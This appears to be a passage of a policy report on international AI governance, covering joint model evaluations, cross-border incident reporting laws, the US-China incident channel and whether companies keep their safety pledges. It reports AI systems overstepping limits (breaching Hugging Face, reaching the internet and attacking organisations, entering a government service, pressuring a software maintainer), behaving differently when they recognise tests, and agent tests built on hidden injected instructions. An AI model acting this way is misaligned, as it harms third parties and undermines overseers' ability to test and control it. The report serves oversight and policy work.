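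Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which focused on language. The final report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers requests involving privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, and the results for each language were within about 10% to 15% of the English result.

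The models were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one of them responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The judge model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, it approved a response that explained what a DNA test on another person's hair would need, but the human grader rejected it. Canadian graders found that a Cantonese prompt about copying *The Waste Land* was no longer harmful in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. The institutes concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally,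 give graders clearer rules for borderline answers and run each test several times, which they had mostly not done.

This exercise is a clear case of synergy between regimes. Few institutes could find reliable graders for ten languages on their own, and a developer that fixes a weakness found by testing in Kiswahili improves the model for Kenyans whether or not Kenya has an AI law.

The third exercise gave AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked outright for help with fraud. Others were innocent, but a web page or file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The two models tested behaved acceptably in 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The rates also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail the test by not completing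 an innocent task. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed in this way.

Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thinks they were simply worse at following them in Farsi, and expects the models to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Seah and colleagues recommend setting separate pass rates for each kind of task, using tools that behave like real ones, and agreeing early on ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. They also advise testers to examine an agent's steps as well as the outcome.

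In the hacking tests, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, and ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. These numbers shouldn't become a standard, because more capable models may well make better use of a higher token limit.

#### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the judges' errors had little control over the judges.

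National income doesn't explain the division of work, since Canada is rich. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This matters to other governments partly because an institute that has only graded answers can't repeat the test if the lead institute loses its funding or its access.

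Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the third, and the US did not take part in that one. The US still contributed indirectly, because the hacking tests used code that CAISI had released. A government can help other regimes by publishing good tools, even when it does not join the exercise.

### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

In 2026 the network turned to written guidance. In February it listed eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They include stating a test's purpose beforehand, reporting methods so others can repeat the work, and considering different languages and cultures. Members hadn't agreed on how much sensitive detail to share or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

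A longer document followed in July, when members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that software can grade. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Those are the tests that matter most for frontier models, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round.

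### Testing by two governments before release

Joint exercises on public models help institutes improve their methods, but governments have to see a model earlier to influence its release. The American and British institutes first shared results from such early testing in November 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released the month before. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary" tests of the model's safety and its biological, cyber and software abilities. They published only the American results for biology. They tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way that December.

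Complementary tests cover more risks for the same effort, but neither team checks the other's findings. Two governments could get some of the extra coverage and some checking by dividing most of the tests between them and each repeating a small random sample of the other's. The partnership has continued to work on methods, and the network's guidance relies on a joint British and American paper about analysing test logs.

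### Which governments get the models

Institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers, who can refuse. Export controls can also end access that a developer is willing to give. Both happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking and available only to approved organisations.

In June 2026, an American export order shut down some versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to a preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access. By 27 June, Anthropic was allowed to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026). The British AI Security Institute was testing Mythos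 5 in July. ENISA was testing it by 10 September, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026) reported that the EU gained access after five months of negotiations and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Meanwhile, Britain's position got worse. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from either company. The reports came after models had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's July tests, and after the White House agreed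 its own testing framework with developers. The timing alone doesn't establish that either event was the cause.

The EU is the only member of the network with a clear legal route to a model, through Article 92 of the AI Act. ENISA still had to negotiate because that power belongs to the Commission and became enforceable only in August, after most of the five months had passed. The power also does not clearly extend to models not yet on the EU market. A right of access is therefore more useful for checking a model after launch than before.

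If the AI Office stops receiving British test results, the Commission can still appoint independent experts under Article 92 to evaluate a model on its behalf. That might let experienced testers from other countries work on models that their own governments can't obtain, though developers would surely insist on strict confidentiality.

### What another country needs to see

Suppose the British institute has tested Birch and wants the AI Office to use its findings. Most of the following requirements come from the network's July guidance:

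1. A written protocol from before the test, with its purpose, its tasks and the rules for passing. Otherwise testers can change the rules after seeing the results.
2. The exact model version and host, and all settings, including prompts, tools, temperature, token limits and whether the safeguards were on.
3. Separate tasks for improving the prompts and for the final score. The guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of tasks for the first purpose and the rest for the second, unless the test is very large.
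4. Full logs of what the model did and how the judge graded it, with human checks on a representative sample.
5. Several runs and an error range.
6. Any sign that the model recognised the test.

Accounting for the margin of error often changes the conclusion. In the third exercise, one agent passed 57.1% of 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points and the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Comparing the two languages task by task might settle the question with less data, but only if the institutes share results for each task. Repeating the tasks ten times would reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but would not show how the agent performs on tasks outside the set.

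Full disclosure can be dangerous when a test concerns weapons or hacking. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for transparency but would let evaluators withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and summary figures and send the full logs to a few partner institutes under a confidentiality agreement. Smaller institutes may not manage all six items. The French institute advises those with few resources to start with light tests and ask which results would change a decision.

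### When every institute gets the same wrong answer

Institutes that share a protocol can agree on results that don't reflect how a model behaves in real use. The network's guidance warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and may detect this without mentioning it. In the third exercise, one agent invented a false identity for a social security application and added a warning to use "such simulations responsibly". In English alone, the two agents gave signs of recognising a simulation at least seven times. If ten institutes had run that task, they might all have recorded the same behaviour, but none would have learned what the agent does when it treats the application as real.

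Institutes should standardise how they record tests more than the tests themselves. If the British, Japanese and Singaporean teams each design a different realistic task for the same danger, a model is less likely to recognise all three as tests, and a fault in one won't affect the others. Their scores will be harder to compare, but that is acceptable when the aim is to find out whether a danger exists. Identical tests are better for tracking a model's progress from one version to the next. Neither approach can rule out that a model is consistently hiding its behaviour, so institutes also need evidence from real use and from research into models' internal workings.

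Testers cannot settle what should count as harm. Canadian and British graders could correctly give different marks to the same answer about copyright if the two countries' laws differ. The countries can still share the cost of producing the answers if each receives the full text and grades it under its own law.

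## Passing on warnings about AI incidents across borders

Tests miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly when a model in use hurts someone. A warning has to pass through six steps to reach a foreign government and do any good. If, for illustration, each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, a warning would make it through all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Reporting directly from the developer to the foreign authority would remove two steps and raise the figure to 66% (0.9⁴). Recent cases show warnings slowing down or stopping at several of the steps.

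| Step | Who acts | Under what duty | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developer, user, hospital or outside tester | The EU code requires developers to monitor models after release; California's SB 53 has no general duty | Nobody connects the harm to a model |
| Classification | Developer | Each law's definition of an incident | The developer decides that the event doesn't qualify |
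| Report at home | Developer | Deadlines from one hour to 15 days | No law covers the model, or the developer reports late |
| Decision to share | Home authority | None towards countries outside its own regime | Secrecy rules, or no reason to bother |
| Receipt | Foreign authority | None, unless an agreement names a contact | The warning reaches the wrong office, or nobody is on duty |
| Action | Foreign authority and developer | Depends on the foreign law | The authority has no power over a developer abroad |

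### Recent cases

Developers hold the logs and are usually best placed to notice a problem, but they can be slow. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the episode, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

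The first people affected may also be abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026. The model was in internal training and evaluation at the time, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. Australia has no frontier AI statute that would have required OpenAI to tell the government.

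In one of the British tests of July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The AI Security Institute found that no harm resulted and published its analysis in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. People in many countries may use the same open software, so their governments had an interest in knowing about the episode. But it may not count as an incident because no one was injured, and reporting duties fall on developers, not on a government body that runs a test.

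Governments sometimes have good reasons not to share warnings. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Other countries may well rely on the same methods, but a warning sent to fifty governments could leak to attackers before anyone had a fix. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, points out that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy therefore gives time for repairs, and is harder to defend if nobody is working on them.

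### What the reporting laws require

The table compares the duties in the legal texts. They apply only to the models, systems and companies that each law covers.

| Rules | What counts | Report to | Deadline | May the authority share it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | National authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
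| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice, for systemic-risk models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; some deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | The law names only recipients within the US |
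| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No express provision |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No separate list; the largest models need a system for monitoring and handling incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | None for individual incidents | No set procedure |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Serious harm to networks, systems or data | Provincial internet regulator; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No set procedure |

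In Europe, Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. Until then, the main reporting duty falls on developers of systemic-risk models. The Act requires them to report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days. The code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

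Most of these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that investigates slowly postpones its own deadline. The EU accepts incomplete first reports, which removes one reason to wait. But authorities cannot easily tell when an engineer first suspected that the model was involved.

Sharing is easiest under EU law. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it. The EU could sign such arrangements with Seoul, London and Tokyo before an incident occurs. California's SB 53 is more restrictive. It lets state officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering trade secrets and national security. A foreign government can count only on the yearly summary,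 which leaves out names. SB 53's 24-hour duty may be looser, because it refers to an "appropriate" authority without saying that it must be American. A developer could perhaps comply by calling the German police, although no court has tested this.

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, under measures in force since November 2025. The measures suit an attack on a network better than a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and they apply only to operators in China. A separate rule from 2021 forbids people from telling foreign organisations, other than the product's maker, about undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products. If that rule covers AI models, a Chinese laboratory that found a serious flaw in Birch could tell Birch's developer but not the British institute.

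South Korea's separate network law requires online service providers to report intrusions within 24 hours. As in China, the government may therefore learn about a hacked server much sooner than about a model that injures people while working as designed.

### One Monday in January

Suppose Birch's developer runs its chatbot from California and updates it over the weekend before Monday 11 January 2027. After the update, the chatbot tells people that two common medicines are safe to take together when they aren't.

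A woman in Seoul who followed this advice collapses at 9:00 on Monday. By 13:00 her doctors have read the conversation on her phone and called the developer's Korean representative. It is then 5:00 in Berlin and 20:00 on Sunday in California. A man in Berlin gets the same advice at 9:00 local time. He dies that afternoon, and by 18:00 the developer knows about both cases.

The developer had four hours to withdraw the update before the man in Berlin asked his question. None of the reporting laws would have required it to warn anyone that fast. The next table shows which authorities it then has to tell, and how that changes if the cause was an intruder who altered Birch's weights rather than a faulty update.

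| Authority | Faulty update | Intruder altered the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Thursday 21 January | Saturday 16 January |
| German regulator | No fixed deadline; it may depend on the AI Office | The same |
| South Korean science ministry | No fixed deadline | Tuesday 12 January, if the network law covers the developer |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Never | Tuesday 26 January |
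| New York's new office | Never | Thursday 14 January |
| US federal agencies | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty, though California may forward its report |
| China, Japan and every other country | Never | Never |

In the intruder case, SB 53 would also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority by Tuesday if lives were still in danger. The faulty update does not have to be reported in California or New York, because the definitions in their laws leave out this kind of harm.

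On Monday evening, though, nobody may know which cause is correct. A developer that expects the harmless-looking explanation can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report to California, then find the intruder a week later. Meanwhile, Korean officials may know about the patient in Seoul and German prosecutors about the death in Berlin, with neither having reason to suspect a common cause. The AI Office is the first body that must be told of the German death, and the report may come ten days later. It is less clear whether the developer must include the Korean injury in that report.

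A useful early warning would need very little confidential information. A warning such as "Birch's update of 9 January gives dangerous advice about these two medicines" reveals no trade secret, and a Korean official could send it to Berlin without waiting for an agreement. Regulators could also ask developers to send the first alert simultaneously to the home authority and to every other country where the affected version is available. Companies would object that an alert might be used as evidence against them in courts in many countries. A rule that an early alert isn't an admission of fault would ease their concern about regulators, although it couldn't prevent lawsuits everywhere.

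Faster alerts would also include more false alarms. Ten developers each sending two alerts a week would produce over 1,000 a year, too many for the AI Office's small evaluation unit to investigate. Senders therefore have to state in each alert whether the harm is continuing and what the recipient can do about it, so that officials can set most alerts aside within minutes.

### A common reporting form

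The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) offers governments a common form for recording incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them compulsory, include what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and which AI system was involved. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The British test would count as a hazard under this definition.

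Some national reports would fill in more of this form than others. A report under SB 53 includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The first report under the EU code also covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response and its advice to the authorities. A Korean analyst who combined Californian and European reports would know much more about the European cases, and could easily take the extra detail as a sign that those incidents were worse.

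The framework has no deadlines, and no company has to use it. It is better suited to learning from past incidents than to sending an urgent warning, since 29 items are too many to fill in quickly. Governments could use a few of its items for the alert and the rest for the later report. If the alert and the report had the same reference number, the AI Office and the Korean ministry could tell that both concerned the same faulty update.

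### Late warnings about radiation and disease

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a state whose accident may affect other countries must notify them "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, place and nature. Each party must name a contact point available at all hours.

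The convention sets no penalty for a country that fails to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air, at levels too low to harm anyone there. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals and probably to Russia's Mayak plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened. The other countries learned of the release from their own instruments, as Sweden had learned of the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

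AI incidents produce nothing like the drifting fallout that can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries. Hospitals, users and security researchers can detect some harm, but a model that misbehaves inside a company may leave no trace outside it. A treaty that copied the nuclear convention's wording would therefore work less well for AI unless governments also had an independent way to learn of incidents, such as whistleblowers, outside testers or access to logs.

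The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, are more precise. A government that learns of a disease outbreak must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it if at least two of these four conditions are met: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and other countries might restrict travel or trade. The WHO may also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

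The WHO's power to use unofficial reports mattered at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. Waiting for a formal notification might have taken longer, but the reply still came later than the rules allow.

Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and other countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that others were punishing it for good science. Similarly, if the first AI company to report a flaw loses its customers while competitors with the same flaw stay silent, the next company will look less closely for flaws. If the danger allows a few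 days' delay, regulators can reduce this problem by asking all developers of similar models to check for the flaw before the regulators name the company that found it.

### The US-China incident channel

The most prominent attempt at an AI warning system between rivals, the US and China, began in September 2026. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks before the leaders' summit, the US proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

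The White House said that the United States and China would have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the White House said both sides had agreed to use in place of "AI". But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to a channel for "AI incidents" and an AI dialogue in November. The difference may be only one of style, but it would matter if an American official thought the channel was for the most advanced models while a Chinese official expected to hear about any serious failure.

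Neither statement defines an incident. It also isn't clear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November, EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the two countries will have to decide which channel to use when a model breaks into a foreign network by itself.

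Chinese negotiators seem to want these gaps filled. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the talks on what the November dialogue should cover. The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

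It is unclear whether the November session took place. The news site Wallstreetcn reported that China's foreign ministry declined on 8 October to give a date or say who would attend. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next session as due that month.

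Governments also need incident reports to send through the channel. In China, a cybersecurity report can go from a company to the provincial regulator and then to Beijing within hours. The US has no federal law requiring frontier developers to report incidents, so Washington may have to rely on voluntary reports or on California, which can forward the reports it receives but gives developers up to 15 days after discovery to file most of them. An American official could therefore first learn about a domestic incident from Beijing. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could begin cooperating with China before the federal government does, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments among those who may receive its reports.

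The two governments could adapt the WHO's four questions to decide when to warn each other. Is the harm serious? Is the model's behaviour unexpected? Could it affect the other country? Could the other government mistake it for an attack? A government would have to call the other if at least two answers were yes. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not require a call, since unexpected behaviour is the only clear yes. A case like the one in Australia would require one if the government system were Chinese, because the behaviour was unexpected and the other government could mistake it for espionage. The cryptographic weaknesses could also qualify, because they are potentially serious and relevant to both countries. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to share such a discovery, so the rule would need an exception for undisclosed vulnerabilities, and each government would have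 to trust the other not to apply it too broadly.

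## Checking that commitments are kept

A warning channel between governments works only if both use it even when the news is embarrassing, and testing agreements and common standards also depend on good faith. Two kinds of promise need checking. Companies promise governments that they will test and protect their models, and governments promise each other that they will apply the rules they agreed on. One kind can be kept while the other is broken. For example, a developer can follow the G7's voluntary code in a country that enforces nothing, and companies can ignore the laws their government passed as promised.

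### What companies did after signing

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on product safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

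The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, although those that make no audio or images passed most of that topic automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies scored 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where eleven got zero. The average is given as 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The 17% figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 20.8%. On another indicator, which is more worrying for other governments, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government, through their agreements with its AI safety institute.

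A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised public reporting on only one of the eight topics, and some have good reason not to describe their security in detail. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything either. Every company reported what its models can do, but would have done so anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, different commitments for different kinds of company, and a public report on what each company did, published some months after signing.

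At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies with such a framework in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Newer evidence suggests that this second promise has weakened. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. All four had signed the Seoul commitments. A developer can therefore pass a check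 on whether it has a framework even after removing the framework's most demanding promise.

Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+ with 2.66 points out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the top three had 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76 points. The institute has changed its indicators since then, so these small rises may not reflect real improvement. The change is less likely to explain xAI's fall from a D to an F. The index also marks companies down for not doing things they never promised to do, so it is a better measure of how careful companies are than of whether they kept their commitments.

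The G7's Hiroshima process relies on companies' own reports. The OECD opened its reporting system in February 2025 and published the first 20 organisations' reports that spring. Each organisation answers the same questions, on topics such as risk evaluation, security and content marking. This creates a modest synergy, because officials in Tokyo and Ottawa can read one report instead of each sending a questionnaire. However, the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and filing is voluntary, so companies with something to hide can choose not to report. Officials can use the reports to learn how a developer organises its safety work, but they need logs, test results or a visit to check that the work was done.

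### From voluntary pledge to legal duty

The signatories of the White House commitments said they would keep them until regulation covering the same issues took effect. That is roughly what happened with one practice, publishing a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the Seoul pledge spread the practice to companies in several countries. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice made a written framework part of the standard way to comply with the AI Act. That September, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers there to have one. Developers that follow the EU code now file their frameworks and model reports with the AI Office through a secure platform, according to the European Commission.

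The pledges made these laws easier to pass because legislators could copy a document that already existed, and companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

It is less clear that the pledges caused the laws. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's duties for the most capable models in December 2023, five months before Seoul, so at most the pledge influenced the code that later filled in the details. In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required a written safety protocol, along with stronger liability for developers. Large developers opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The parts that later became law were mostly those that companies had already accepted. The pledges may therefore have limited what the laws required, as well as making them easier to pass.

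Other pledges did not become requirements, such as the White House signatories' promise to support AI research on cancer and climate change, which is in neither SB 53 nor the EU code. Anyone who looks only at safety frameworks will overestimate how often soft law becomes hard law.

The rules for developers' frameworks have also become stricter about form than about content. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally raise its danger threshold as long as it explains why. The EU code gives the AI Office more grounds to object, since developers must show that a model's remaining risks are acceptable. This may not stop a company from raising its threshold unless the office challenges the change.

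### The first EU enforcement steps

The AI Office began by requesting information from companies on 24 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 91* summary explains that the office may hold a structured dialogue with a company before making a request, and that a formal request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. These are close to the topics on which the White House signatories had disclosed least, and this time the companies have a legal duty to answer.

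The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the recipients were spread across the world, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler notes that the office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Because the office is so small, it may learn more from outside tips than from its own inspections.

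The harder cases began before the Commission could enforce anything. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

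In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it sent more questions, listed by Uuk, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc's 6 December report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

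The Commission may not win these cases, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the breaches as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. If that fails, the EU's strongest powers will turn out not to cover research inside AI labs, even though it produced the most serious incidents of the year.

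### Enforcement or coordination

A government short of staff could reasonably question assigning any of them to coordination. If companies break rules at home and nobody punishes them, matching those rules to another country's unenforced rules achieves nothing. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues for enforcement. Its signatories, who include campaign groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary, and to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

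They are right that someone has to be able to punish a false declaration. But the first EU cases show how much an enforcer depends on information from elsewhere. Both developers are American, and the Commission had to ask them whether they had harmed anyone in Europe. British and American testers may have seen similar behaviour in the same models. The letter itself supports Canada's proposal for an international AI body, the Technology Stability Board.

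Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that no single government will have the capacity to govern advanced AI, and that many overlapping groups can respond faster and keep working if one of them fails. Their argument is good for sharing knowledge but weaker for compliance, because even when every official in a network knows that a company broke its promise, at least one member still needs the power to act.

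Fines deter more when leads from foreign testers make violations easier to detect. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could save $5 million by skipping a test. The largest EU fine would be 3% of turnover, or $600 million. If the AI Office has a 0.5% chance of catching the developer, the expected fine is $3 million and skipping the test is still profitable. If leads from foreign testers raise the chance to 2%, the expected fine is $12 million and skipping the test is no longer profitable. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so a fine for one violation wouldn't deter this developer even if the state were certain to catch it.

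These numbers are invented, and companies care about their reputation as well as fines. Still, the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Coordination can raise the chance of detection, but that doesn't increase the expected penalty if there is no fine, so a country without penalties should introduce them first. The EU has large fines and few inspectors, so it probably gains more from another good source of information than from higher fines.

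The benefit isn't automatically mutual, because the AI Office can't share companies' confidential replies with a South Korean regulator without an arrangement between the two.

### How other fields check on governments

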